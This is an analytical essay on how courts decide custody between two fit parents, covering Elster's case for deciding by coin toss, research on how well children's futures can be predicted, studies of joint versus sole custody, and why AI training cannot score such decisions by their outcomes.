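One objection is that the girl is not a party to the deal. Brinig compares divorcing parents to two businesses that sign a contract to make cement while the neighbors put up with the dust. The Supreme Court held in Ford v. Ford (1962) that custody often cannot be left to parents, because emotion and prejudice cloud their judgment. A might also give up time with the girl because A needs money, or accept a bad arrangement because A is afraid of B.

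Courts have formal power to reject such agreements, but they rarely examine them closely. Mnookin and Kornhauser cite an English study in which judges changed where the child would live in only 0.6% of uncontested cases. In Connecticut, the average hearing for an uncontested divorce took four minutes. Mnookin and Kornhauser proposed that courts intervene only in cases of fraud or overreaching, or where the arrangement would endanger the child under ordinary neglect laws. This would bring the law closer to what judges already did, but it would leave a frightened parent with little protection unless somebody asked how the parents had reached their agreement.

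Agreements are also easier to reach when a court will enforce them. In *Beyond the Best Interests of the Child* (1973), Joseph Goldstein, Anna Freud and Albert Solnit proposed that the parent with custody should alone decide whether the other could visit. They wanted to protect the child's bond with one parent from continuing disputes. Mnookin and Kornhauser replied that the proposal would cause more disputes at the time of the divorce. Suppose B would happily accept 30% of the girl's time. If A could cancel B's visits at any point, B could not rely on A's promise and might fight for full custody instead.

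Existing law has a milder form of this problem, since a court can reopen custody while the child is a minor. In many places a parent must first show a substantial change in circumstances. This requirement makes promises more dependable without forcing the child to live with an arrangement that no longer works.

In *Who Knows What Is Best for Children?*, Kimberly Emery and Robert Emery discuss honoring agreements between parents who live apart. They point out that many more families may need a court now than when Mnookin wrote in 1975. In 2010, 40.8% of American births were to unmarried parents, and only about half of those parents were living together. If a couple separated before the birth, a court applying a caretaking rule may have little shared history to go on, but the parents can still make an agreement.

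A custody law cannot rely on agreement alone, because some parents will never agree. Mnookin and Kornhauser suggest several reasons. One parent may want to punish the other, or be unable to bear talking to them. Both may overestimate their chances in court, or make threats they feel they have to carry out. Sometimes no compromise is possible, as when B takes a job in a distant city and the girl can attend school in only one of the two places. Equal time would not work for that family either. Goldstein, Freud and Solnit suggested that equally acceptable parents who both claim custody should draw straws.

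## Deciding by lot

Goldstein, Freud and Solnit suggested that equally acceptable parents draw straws. If A and B did this, they would know within a minute where their daughter was going to live. Karl O. Moene similarly proposed a coin toss at a seminar in Oslo in about 1984, and Jon Elster thought the idea worth pursuing. *Solomonic Judgments* (Elster, 1987) made it part of an attack on the best-interests standard. Elster then developed a general theory of lotteries in two lectures, *Taming Chance* (1987).

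### Elster's case for the coin

In the lectures, Elster compares a coin toss with a contested custody hearing under the best-interests standard. He leaves out the few cases in which evidence of neglect, abuse or psychiatric disorder shows that one parent is clearly unfit. He agrees with Mnookin that the standard does not settle most other cases. He considers this in itself an argument for a lottery, but he puts more weight on the harm that a long search for the better parent does to the child.

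A court case usually makes the parents more hostile to each other, and Elster thinks the effect on the child is devastating. A coin toss avoids most of this "process damage". He leaves out the expense to the parents and the courts because he thinks it should not prevent doing what is best for the child. He argues that trying to find the better home may itself harm her, much as patients may die while doctors deliberate over which of them to treat.

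Other critics of custody law agree that the effect is harmful. *A Cogent Case for a New Child Custody Standard* endorses the view that adversarial litigation seriously worsens conflict between parents. Guggenheim (1994), in *The Best Interests of the Child*, calls it a paradox that courts using the best-interests standard often reach results that are bad for the child. But Elster may overstate the harm, as Schneider objected.

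The argument about harm would support any quick method, including an automatic preference for mothers. Elster therefore needs further reasons to prefer a coin toss. One is that a lottery is simple and works for any two parents. Another is that it avoids the effort people waste trying to meet any criterion they can influence. He concludes that lotteries are permissible when reasons cannot settle the matter, and that these advantages make them the rational choice.

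He still held this view two decades later. In *When the lottery is fairer than rational choice*, an interview with Guénard and Landemore (2008), he said that tossing a coin at the outset would have been "much wiser" in "a great many cases". But he also recalled telling a radio audience in Chicago that it would never happen.

Elster explains this resistance by arguing that people prefer "the rituals of reason" to admitting reason's limits. He describes an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, who offered people two apartments and let them either take one or keep looking, at the risk of losing both. Some people saw two good apartments, one cheaper and the other closer to campus. Others saw two fairly poor ones, one of which was both cheaper and closer. More people kept looking when the apartments were good, although they had less to gain, apparently because they disliked making a close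 decision. A judge facing a close custody decision can similarly put it off by ordering another evaluation. The experiment makes Elster's explanation plausible, but it does not show that judges order evaluations for this reason.

### When a hearing is worth its cost

A simple inequality captures the argument about harm. Let p be the probability that a court picks the better home, d the difference between the homes on the earlier scale of 0 to 100, and c the harm that the court case does to the child. A coin picks the better home half the time, so a hearing is worth holding only if:

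(p − 0.5) × d > c

Suppose the girl would score 70 in one home and 50 in the other, so that d is 20. A coin toss would give her 60 on average. A judge who is right 55% of the time would raise this to 61, but if the case itself lowers her score by 3 points, she would average 58, which is 2 points less than with the coin.

| Change to the example | Gain from a hearing | Harm | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
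| **None (p = 0.55, d = 20, c = 3)** | 1 | 3 | Coin, by 2 |
| **The judge is right 75% of the time** | 5 | 3 | Hearing, by 2 |
| **The homes differ by 80 points** | 4 | 3 | Hearing, by 1 |
| **The case costs the child half a point** | 1 | 0.5 | Hearing, by 0.5 |

If only one value changes, the hearing is better than the coin when p is above 65%, d is above 60 or c is below 1. The judge in the earlier calculation, who was right 65% of the time, would do only as well as the coin. Even a judge who never made a mistake would improve on the coin by an average of only half of d, so if the homes differ by less than 6 points, no judge could make up for the 3 points the child loses through the case. The same test applies to any evaluator, judge or AI model proposed as an improvement on a coin.

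In practice p and d tend to rise together. If B were violent, the homes might differ by 60 points and a judge might spot the better one 90% of the time. The hearing would then leave the child 24 points better off, which is why Elster makes an exception for unfit parents.

That exception is also a weakness in his proposal. Somebody has to decide whether a parent is unfit, and a parent who dislikes even odds has a reason to accuse the other of being unfit. Parents already allege domestic violence in most contested cases. If an inquiry into fitness harms the child by 2 points and a full hearing harms her by 3, tossing a coin spares her only 1 point, which is what she loses by giving up the judge's slightly better guess.

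The coin should also be compared with other quick methods. Suppose a caretaking rule picked the better home 60% of the time and caused no more conflict than a coin. With d at 20, the rule would be worth 2 points more to the child than the coin. But parents in Minnesota fought over who had done what. If such a fight harmed the child by more than 2 points, the coin would be better, because it leaves the parents no facts to dispute.

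### Indifference, ignorance and incommensurability

Elster discusses several situations in which reasons run out, and they do not support a lottery equally well.

A person is indifferent between options that are equally good, either because they are identical, like two cans of the same soup, or because their advantages cancel out exactly. Elster notes that South Dakota breaks ties in congressional elections by lot. Since the tied candidates have the same number of votes, nobody can object that the state picked the one with fewer.

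Ignorance is different because one home may in fact be better, and a coin toss then sends half of the children to the worse one. The inequality describes this situation. The case for the coin would weaken if courts found a better or gentler way to compare parents.

Options are incommensurable when there is no common scale for ranking them. Elster asks how anyone could compare a general's past contribution to society with a factory worker's. If the girl's close and contented life with A and her more accomplished life with B are incommensurable, d has no value and the inequality cannot be applied. The argument for a lottery is then stronger in one respect, because neither home is better and even a wiser judge could not find one that is.

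People can sometimes agree on a scale anyway. In 1945 the US Army decided which soldiers went home first by awarding points for factors such as length of service, danger and dependents, with weights partly based on a survey of soldiers and civilians. Elster thinks this worked because nearly everyone agreed that service in the war mattered most, and the army could measure it easily. A legislature could survey people about childhood too, but the qualities most of them care about, such as a parent's warmth, would be much harder to measure.

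The distinction between indifference and incommensurability helps explain why a coin toss over a child is so uncomfortable. Which of two lives she leads matters enormously to the girl, even if nobody can say that one is better, whereas it doesn't matter which can of soup a shopper takes home.

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). People choose when they take an option for a reason that favors it over the others, and pick when they have no such reason, as a shopper does among identical cans of soup. A judge who has no reason to prefer either parent in a custody case can only pick, even if her ruling gives reasons. If she picks by instinct, she may favor mothers, as many judges did in Rachlinski and Wistrich's experiment, whereas a fair coin would give each parent an equal chance.

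Even a coin toss requires some picking, because somebody has to decide that heads means A. Using a second toss to decide this would raise the same question. Whoever decides can cheat if the parents use something less reliable than a coin. Elster retells Herodotus's story that Darius and his rivals agreed to give the Persian empire to the man whose horse neighed first at a certain place. Darius made sure his horse had already met a mare there. One of Elster's remedies is to have one parent name the event that will settle the matter and the other say which result favors whom.

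### Deciding when only second-order reasons remain

Government agencies also have to make decisions that depend on facts nobody knows. Vermeule (2017), in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, argues that it can be rational for them to decide arbitrarily. He distinguishes a first-order reason, which favors one option over the others, from a second-order reason, which is a reason to make some decision. A legal deadline is a second-order reason because it obliges an official to decide without favoring any option.

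In Vermeule's main example, the US secretary of the interior had to decide whether a small desert lizard was a threatened species. Biologists had discredited the old method of counting the lizards by their droppings, and a newer method had not yet produced reliable figures. The secretary found that the lizards were surviving in most of their range, but a federal appeals court rejected the finding for lack of evidence. One judge dissented, calling the matter "anybody's guess". Vermeule thinks the judge was right, because the opposite finding would have had no better support.

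Vermeule derives a test for courts from this. If a court could overturn either decision on the same ground, the agency probably had no first-order reason to give. Suppose an appeals court reversed an award of custody to A because the evidence did not show that the girl would be better off with A. If it would have to reverse an award to B for the same reason, asking the trial judge for a better explanation will only encourage her to invent one.

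He extends the argument to the question of when to stop investigating. Nobody can be sure whether one more study would help without investigating that too, and the same problem then applies to that investigation. He borrows a comparison with mushroom pickers, who must at some point stop exploring the forest and start picking. But he agrees with a court that made the National Park Service study the effects of cruise ships in Alaska's Glacier Bay, because inexpensive studies could have answered the question. In custody cases, this suggests that a judge should check the police and school records before deciding by lot, but need not order a third psychological report.

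Vermeule thinks an immediate coin toss "might be the best feasible decision-making procedure" in custody disputes, but he relies on Elster and Mnookin, so this is not independent support. He admits that American courts are hostile to randomization. In Judulang v. Holder, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that if immigration officials used a coin to decide who could apply for relief from deportation, the Supreme Court would reverse the policy "in an instant". Vermeule reads this narrowly because the officials' actual criteria had little to do with the purposes of immigration law. His reading is possible, but a legislature that wanted courts to toss coins would be wise to say so explicitly.

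His argument is also easier to accept for lizards than for families. Nobody owes a lizard an explanation.

### Reasons for the losing parent

Chambers called custody by lottery "callous, an evasion of responsibilities" to children and to justice. Elster sympathizes more with the view of Goldstein, Freud and Solnit that "simplicity is the ultimate sophistication in deciding a child's placement". He thinks people who lose a lottery have a right to equal concern and respect, but not to a finely tuned evaluation.

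A court could still explain to B that both parents were fit, that it could not tell which home was better, and that trying to find out would have hurt their daughter. This second-order reason is honest, and Elster considers honesty the basic reason for using lotteries. He quotes Samuel Johnson's remark that people who deliberate about how to live must "after long expence of thought, conclude by chance".

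It is doubtful that parents would find losing custody easier to bear if it were decided by lot. After Elster's radio broadcast, a caller said that he and his wife had missed a chance to adopt a child because they lost a draw, and had felt much happier than if someone had judged them unsuitable. But Guénard and Landemore suggested to Elster that people mind losing what they have more than failing to gain something, and he agreed that losing custody of one's own child would hurt far more.

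In the lectures, he had been skeptical of consolation as a reason for lotteries. If a court could rank parents easily and reliably, nobody would accept a coin toss merely to spare the loser's feelings. He also cited a study of the American military draft in which men who lost the lottery tended to think less of themselves. And he expected some people to accept a lottery before the result was known, then complain afterward that nobody had given them a fair hearing.

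The case for requiring a court to give reasons is therefore weak when the court would have to invent them, but it remains strong when the court can answer the question. If a mother says that her husband beats her and he denies it, for example, both should get a hearing.

### Past care and weak claims

Under a lottery, A's 70% share of the care would not affect the outcome. Bartlett argues in *Prioritizing Past Caretaking In Child Custody Decisionmaking* that past care is the factor most likely to match what both parents expect. If B won custody of the girl by a coin toss, A would have good reason to feel cheated.

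Elster answers that custody is about the child's welfare, and that parents' rights are secondary at best. This reply is weaker than it looks, because past care may also be evidence about the child's welfare. Elsewhere in the lectures, he accepts that rewarding contributions is often fairer than treating everyone the same.

A weighted lottery would be a compromise. The philosopher John Broome proposed to Elster that when people have unequal claims to something indivisible, their chances should match the strength of their claims. Parent A would then have a 70% chance of winning. Elster tentatively rejected the idea because the result would seem monstrously unjust whenever the person with the stronger claim lost.

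There is also less need for a lottery when the parents can share. Elster observes that people tend to draw lots for things that would lose their value if divided. In the Gospel of John, the soldiers at the crucifixion split Jesus's clothes four ways but cast lots for his coat, which had no seam. Custody is different because a court can divide a child's time between the parents. Elster praises a Swedish practice under which two men who were equally likely to be a child's father shared the cost of supporting the child. The man who was not the father wrongly paid half, but neither man risked paying the full amount by mistake. The approximation rule has a similar advantage over a weighted lottery, since A gets 70% of the time without risking the loss of most of it.

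The other serious problem is that a lottery encourages weak claims. A parent who has done little of the childcare will often concede today, because a court case is expensive and likely to fail. A free coin toss would give that parent an even chance of winning. Elster similarly argues that even if expert reviewers are unreliable, awarding research grants at random would change who applied.

A few weak claims could cancel the benefit of deciding by lot. In the first example above, the coin toss leaves each child 2 points better off, a total of 20 points over ten disputed cases. Now suppose that a parent who would otherwise have conceded makes a claim because of the lottery, and that the other parent's home is better for the child by 20 points. The toss leaves that child 10 points worse off on average, so two such claims cancel the gain from all ten cases.

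The coin toss can matter even if the parents never hold it. If the winner got nearly all of the girl's time, A might settle for less than half to avoid the gamble, as under the best-interests standard. B could also threaten A more cheaply, since B would no longer need a lawyer to carry out the threat.

Elster sees some merit in drawing lots only among candidates who meet a minimum standard, for school admissions and similar decisions. A legislature could likewise allow the coin toss only when both parents had done a substantial share of the care. That would exclude most weak claims, but parents near the threshold would then argue about their share. Parents who had passed the threshold, however, would gain nothing by collecting evidence of each other's failings. Only experience with such a law could show which effect was larger.

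### The judge who tossed a coin

Courts have occasionally decided cases by lot. Elster mentions an English decision of 1665 that allowed jurors who could not agree to cast lots instead of facing a retrial. The courts abandoned the practice eleven years later, and by the eighteenth century it was a serious offense.

A modern judge lost his job after deciding a dispute by lot. *Judicial Inquiry and Review Commission of Virginia v. James Michael Shull* (Keenan, 2007) recounts that Judge Shull tossed a coin in open court when two parents could not agree on who would have the better part of a holiday with their child. He first explained that he wanted to encourage the parents to settle the matter themselves and to show them that his own award "would be as random as a coin toss". He also said that neither parent had objected. He later conceded that he had been wrong.

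Bdaily's *Judge sacked after coin toss verdict* (2007) quotes the Virginia Supreme Court's view that a judge's coin toss "suggests that courts do not decide cases on their merits". The headline is misleading about why the judge, Shull, lost his job, because he also faced graver charges. In another case, he had twice told a woman seeking protection from her husband to lower her pants in the courtroom so that he could inspect a wound. His removal therefore does not show that a coin toss alone would end a judge's career.

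The court's objection is still a good one against Shull. The law required him to decide on the merits, and he used a method of his own instead. He had not shown that the merits could not settle the dispute, and he could have had the parents alternate the holiday each year.

The objection is much weaker against a legislature that openly adopts a lottery for cases it has defined in advance. Officials who draw the names of jurors or conscripts are carrying out the law, and few people accuse them of abdicating. A custody statute could allow a coin flip only for fit parents who had shared the care about equally and could not divide the child's week, for instance because one was moving to a distant city. The primary-caretaker rule does not settle such a case. A judge could still hold a full hearing, but only if she expected it to do the child more good than harm.

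## What research can and cannot predict about a child's future

Whether a hearing can do a child more good than harm depends on how well anyone can predict children's lives. Defenders of judicial discretion need useful predictions about individual children, but supporters of a rule need only averages. If most children do better with the parent who raised them, a legislature can act on that without knowing which children are the exceptions. A lottery is most attractive if research can supply neither kind of prediction, because a court would then have no relevant knowledge to ignore by tossing a coin.

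Since Mnookin wrote in 1975, researchers have collected facts about thousands of children and tested how well those facts predict what happened to the children later.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known test of how well a child's future can be predicted. It used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Interviewers questioned the parents at the birth and several more times until the child was nine. They also tested the children, observed their homes, and eventually surveyed their teachers. The study collected 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families.

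In 2017, 160 teams used this information to predict six outcomes when the child was fifteen: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the family had suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams built their models using the outcomes for half of the families. The organizers tested the models on families whose outcomes the teams had never seen.

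They scored each model by R-squared (R²), which measures how much smaller its squared errors are than those from guessing the average for every family. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even at 0.2, a model's typical error is 89% as large as the error from guessing the average.

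The organizers also built a simple model that used four facts. Three described the mother at the child's birth: her race or ethnicity, her education and whether she was married. The fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine. The best teams did only slightly better than this model, and many other teams did worse.

The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They tended to be wrong about the same children, especially those with unusually high or low grades, so a single weak method can't explain the pattern.

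### Why the predictions went wrong

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far from what the best model had predicted. They explain the errors with a standard formula:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

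Irreducible error arises because children who look identical in the data turn out differently. A better algorithm cannot remove it, but better information about the children might. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction for a child and the true average outcome among children with the same data. Researchers can reduce it with more cases or a better method.

One boy, whom the researchers call Charles, attended an online school. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but he reported 1.75. That term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games instead of working. A girl called Bella began to struggle at school after her father died. Charles's move and the death of Bella's father both happened after the interviewers had collected the childhood data, so no model could have used them.

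Other errors came from facts that the survey had missed or measured crudely. Lola's grades were much better than predicted, and interviewers learned that an elderly neighbor had looked after her before school and her grandparents had helped her get into a better school. At nine, Hennessey had described herself as "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. Other children gave the same answer, but Hennessey's mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. The model predicted a grade average of 2.71 for Hennessey, and she reported 1.25.

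A judge might well learn at a hearing about a helpful neighbor or violent arguments, which is a good reason to think that courts could sometimes do better than the models. But a judge deciding where a six-year-old will live cannot know that a parent will die when the child is eleven, and has to look twelve years ahead, twice as far as the teams did.

Lundberg and colleagues also found no short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The facts that mattered differed from one child to the next. Collecting more facts also creates a problem, because someone has to work out what each fact means in combination with the others. Fitting a fairly simple model that uses 1,000 facts singly and in pairs means estimating 500,500 numbers, and the teams had 2,121 families to learn from.

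This difficulty is worse for a judge. She may hear details about A and B that no survey would record, which would make the irreducible error smaller than it is with survey data alone. But she hardly ever finds out how the children in her earlier cases fared, so she has almost no evidence about what such details lead to.

### Hundreds of outcomes

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, tested whether the six outcomes in the Challenge were unusually hard to predict. They trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes at age fifteen from the same study. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average.

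They then compared each chosen model with one that used a single fact. The chosen models improved R² by a median of 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of the outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the improvement was typically 0.06.

| Outcome when the child was fifteen | R² |
|---|---|
| **Main caregiver married to the child's other parent** | 0.63 |
| **Child's measured height** | 0.62 |
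| **Household income** | 0.53 |
| **Median outcome about a parent only** | 0.11 |
| **Median outcome about the child only** | 0.02 |

These figures suggest that a court could predict fairly well that B will go on earning more than A. It would have much more trouble predicting how the money will affect their daughter.

Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods that they could apply to hundreds of outcomes at once, and a specialist might build a better model for a single outcome. But for the outcomes that also appeared in the Challenge, their models did about as well as the winning teams'. The researchers trained and tested their models on children of the same generation, which is easier than predicting the lives of children growing up later.

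The Challenge does not show that lives are inherently unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that this would follow only if the models were close to the best possible and the data left out nothing important. The Challenge had few families relative to the number of facts about each, and the interviews uncovered important omissions. Some adult outcomes are also easier to predict. They cite a study of people in their forties in which a model of hourly wages reached an R² of 0.53. They accept the narrower conclusion that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, particularly for young people and disadvantaged groups.

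### Newer methods and richer records

Much larger datasets have improved predictions less than one might expect. In Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues' *Births are difficult to predict* (2026), 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. Some models used government records covering about six million people, while others used a survey with outcomes for only 1,382.

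Sivak and colleagues scored the models by F1, which combines the share of actual parents that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, with 1 as a perfect score. The best survey model scored 0.76, and the best model using government records scored 0.59. New births were more common in the survey sample, which made a high score easier to get, but the survey model still did at least as well as the records model after the researchers corrected for this. A large language model and a neural network built for life histories both scored 0.57 on the government records, slightly below an older method.

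Unlike the records, the survey included people's own plans. A model using only whether and when people intended to have children scored 0.64. This gives some support to holding hearings, since a judge can ask B about plans to move or change jobs. But B may be trying to win custody, and would then have more reason to mislead than someone answering an anonymous survey.

Chance also limits how well any model can predict. Sivak and colleagues simulated the luck involved in conception and pregnancy, and estimated that it would limit even an ideal survey model to a score between 0.86 and 0.94. The best actual model scored well below that range, so this luck explains only part of the error.

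Language models have done better elsewhere. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained one on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. Given part of a person's history, the model correctly predicted both the next major event and the person's age at the time in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best older method. Most of the improvement was in the timing, since the older method predicted the event itself nearly as well (58.2%, compared with 61.6% for the language model). This is progress, but predicting someone's next job change or school certificate means looking much less far ahead than predicting how a six-year-old will be doing at eighteen.

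### Average results in joint and sole custody

Lundberg and colleagues note that predictions about groups can be accurate even when predictions about individuals are not. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. The most direct evidence for custody rules comes from comparing children in joint custody with children in sole custody.

Bauserman (2002), in *Child Adjustment in Joint-Custody Versus Sole-Custody Arrangements*, combined 33 such studies covering 814 children in joint custody and 1,846 in sole custody. On average, children in joint custody were better adjusted by 0.23 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. The advantage was 0.29 for joint physical custody. For school results it was about 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero.

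These differences are small. If the scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.29 means that a randomly chosen child in joint physical custody would be better adjusted than a randomly chosen child in sole custody about 58% of the time. With no difference, the figure would be 50%.

Even this small advantage may not come from the living arrangement. Parents who get along are more likely to share care, and their children would probably do better under any arrangement. Bauserman found that parents with joint custody reported less conflict, including before or around the time they separated.

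Suppose 100 cooperative couples have children who score 70, and 100 hostile couples have children who score 60, regardless of the care arrangement. If 60 of the cooperative couples and 20 of the hostile ones choose shared care, the children in shared care will average 67.5 and the others 63.3. Shared care will look about 4 points better, although it has no effect on the scores.

Supporters of joint custody reply that its advantage remains when researchers account for such differences. Linda Nielsen, who reviewed 60 studies, made this case to the Kansas Legislature (2018) when it was considering changes to custody law. Complex Family Law (2018), a law firm's website, quotes her results for the 19 studies that considered conflict between the parents. Children in joint physical custody did better on every measure in nine of these studies and at least as well on every measure in another seven.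 In the other three, they did worse on one measure.

That pattern is consistent, but a count of favorable studies does not show how large the benefit is or whether the parents differed in ways that nobody measured. Braver and Votruba (2018), in *Does Joint Physical Custody "Cause" Children's Better Outcomes?*, warn that many of the favorable studies have flawed designs. Vowels, Comolli and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review and theoretical comparison of children's outcomes in post-separation living arrangements*, reviewed 39 more recent studies. About half found that children did better in shared care than with one parent, and none supported the idea that moving between homes makes shared care worse. But only two of the 39 used data from more than one point in the child's life.

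A large sample does not solve this problem. *Living in two homes* (2013) analyzed a survey of 164,580 Swedish schoolchildren and found that those in joint physical custody had better wellbeing than those living mostly or only with one parent. But the children answered the survey only once, after their parents had chosen a living arrangement.

*Mental Health in Schoolchildren in Joint Physical Custody* (Hjern, Urhoj and colleagues, 2021) used better data. The study followed 31,519 Danish children who had lived with both parents as babies, and it included information on the parents' income, education, psychiatric history and relationship before any separation. At eleven, 11.7% of the children in joint physical custody had a high score for emotional and behavioral difficulties, compared with about 18% of those in sole custody. Adjusting for the parents' earlier circumstances reduced the gap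 but did not eliminate it.

Hjern and colleagues also looked at how much each child had changed since the age of seven. Among children whose parents had separated since then, difficulties increased by about a tenth of a standard deviation less in joint custody than in sole custody with a new partner in the home. This comparison is more convincing than the earlier ones because it removes differences that existed when the children were seven. But parents who later chose to share care may also have handled the separation more calmly.

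Researchers can also adjust for too much. Hjern and colleagues cite a study of 37 countries in which the advantage of joint custody was no longer statistically significant after researchers adjusted for family wealth and how well the children got on with their parents. If joint custody helps children partly by keeping them close to both parents, adjusting for those relationships would hide some of its benefit.

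Even if shared care were proven to benefit children, that would not show which rule is best for the daughter of A and B. Most of the studies that Bauserman combined defined joint custody by the time spent with each parent, typically at least 25%. Vowels and colleagues counted any share from 30% to 70% as shared care. The approximation rule would give B 30% of the girl's time, so both it and equal time would meet both definitions. The evidence would favor either arrangement over one in which she saw B only two weekends a month.

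It would also come mostly from parents who, unlike A and B, could agree. Bauserman included one study of parents with unusually severe conflict, and the 88 children in it did almost equally well in joint and sole custody. A study that small is weak evidence, but it concerned the kind of family that judges see.

### Predicting the difference between two homes

These prediction studies all tested how well a model could forecast the life a person actually led. A judge instead needs to predict how the girl's life with A would differ from her life with B. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) similarly separates how hard an outcome is to predict from whether an intervention affects some people differently from others.

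A judge could predict children's scores poorly and still reliably predict which home is better for a child. Suppose luck typically moves a child's score up or down by 20 points, wherever she lives, and living with a parent like A always adds 5 points. If half the children live with such a parent, a model that predicts scores from where each child lives will have an R² of only about 0.015. Yet a judge who knew about the 5 points would choose the better home every time.

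By contrast, Cantrell and colleagues predicted height with an R² of 0.62. But the girl would presumably grow about equally tall in either home, so even an excellent forecast of her height would not help in choosing between them.

The poor results in the Challenge therefore do not prove that judges choose badly, but they do count against some confident arguments in court. For instance, if a higher family income gave most children a large advantage, it should have helped the models predict how the children were doing at fifteen. The models might have missed a moderate effect because they were trained on few families, or missed an effect that helps some children and harms others. But B's lawyer could not cite this research to show that B's income will make much difference to the girl.

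For a hearing, the relevant R² is for the difference between the homes. The table below assumes the homes differ by 20 points on average, each parent is equally likely to have the better one, and the differences follow a bell curve. The gain over a coin toss is then half the average difference times the square root of R².

| R² for the difference between the homes | How often the judge picks the better home | Average gain over a coin toss |
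|---|---|---|
| **0.03** | 56% | 1.7 points |
| **0.20** | 65% | 4.5 points |
| **0.50** | 75% | 7.1 points |

The gains are larger than in the earlier coin-toss calculation, where the homes always differed by exactly 20 points. Here the judge makes most of her mistakes when the homes are nearly equal, and those mistakes do the child little harm. If the court case harms the child by 3 points, the hearing is worth holding once R² exceeds 0.09. The judge's R² would be well above that if she predicted the difference as well as the best teams predicted grades, but below it if she did only as well as Cantrell and colleagues' median model.

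Nobody can calculate this R² directly, because nobody sees how the same child does in both homes. But researchers can estimate average differences if something other than the parents' choice determines where children live.

A change in custody law can help researchers estimate the effect of shared care. Suppose a state adopts an equal-time presumption, and the proportion of separated families who share care rises from 20% to 30%. If children's average score then rises by half a point more than in a similar state that kept its old law, the benefit to the children whose arrangements changed would be 0.5 ÷ 0.10, or 5 points. This calculation works only if the new law affected the children in no other way. That is a strong assumption, because custody laws also change how parents bargain over money and may influence whether they separate.

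Researchers could also use disagreement between judges to study the effects of equal time. In a court that assigns cases by rotation, similar families come before different judges, some of whom order equal time far more often than others. Researchers could follow the children and compare those assigned to judges who order it more often with those assigned to judges who order it less often. The results would reflect families whose order depended on the judge, and these are the close cases in which courts most need guidance.

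Both designs produce averages, which are more useful to a legislature than to a judge. To help a judge, researchers would have to show that the effect of an arrangement varies with facts she can establish at a hearing, such as the child's age or how far apart the parents live. They would need to study many more families, because each comparison uses only some of them. They would also need a measure of the children's well-being that people with different values would accept.

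Liu and colleagues propose using their language model to explore how a life might have gone differently. A court could enter the girl's history twice, placing her with a different parent each time, and read two detailed accounts of her next twelve years. Researchers could eventually compare the account for the parent she lived with to what happened, but they would have no way to check the other.

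## What an AI can be trained toward when no outcome can be scored

Developers train an AI model by scoring its answers, but they couldn't score a custody decision between two fit parents by its results, because they too would see only one of the two futures. They would have to score something else, such as how closely the answer matches past rulings or how much people like it. What they chose to score would largely determine which parent the model picks for the daughter of Parents A and B.

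### How training on results works

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts the same problem several times, a checker scores each attempt, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The checker can compare a math answer with the known solution or run a computer program that the model wrote.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses a common version of this method, which compares each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model attempts a math problem eight times and gets it right twice. With right answers scored 1 and wrong answers 0, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the right answers more likely, because they score 0.75 above the average, and the wrong answers less likely, because they score 0.25 below it.

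Suppose a model is asked eight times whether a girl should live with A or B, and it answers A five times and B three times. A checker that cannot tell which answer is right has to give all eight the same score. Every score then equals the average, so the model learns nothing. Random scores would be no better, because they would push the model toward A in one case and toward B in the next. The model can learn only if the checker scores some answers higher than others, and somebody has to supply a reason for doing so.

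*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Wei, lists five properties that make a task easy to train for: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and a checker can test a solution in seconds, test many at once, measure their quality with little noise, and rank them from better to worse. Custody rulings lack the first property, because people do not agree on what makes one choice between fit parents better than another. A computer could grade thousands of rulings at once, but that would not resolve the disagreement. Karpathy, another AI researcher, thinks this dependence on checking explains why AI has advanced rapidly in math and code and more slowly in tasks that call for context and common sense.

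### Costly, slow and impossible checks

Unlike custody decisions, most tasks that are hard to check can be checked with enough money or time.

| Why the answer is hard to check | Example | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | Whether a laboratory result holds up | Pay to repeat the experiment |
| **Expertise** | Whether a legal brief misreads a precedent | Hire experienced lawyers |
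| **Delay** | Whether a business plan will make money | Wait a year, then score the plan |
| **No later answer** | Whether the girl would have done better with the other parent | Score something else |

In a custody case, an AI might forecast whether B will still live near the better school in two years. A developer could collect thousands of such forecasts and score them when the time came. An expert could check whether a bank statement supports B's account of the family's finances. But neither waiting nor asking an expert can reveal what would have happened if custody had been decided differently.

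Research fields differ in a similar way. Engineers can often measure progress with a single number, and biologists can repeat one another's experiments. Philosophers mostly have to think and argue, and they still disagree about centuries-old questions. Weighing a child's security against her achievement is closer to philosophy than to biology.

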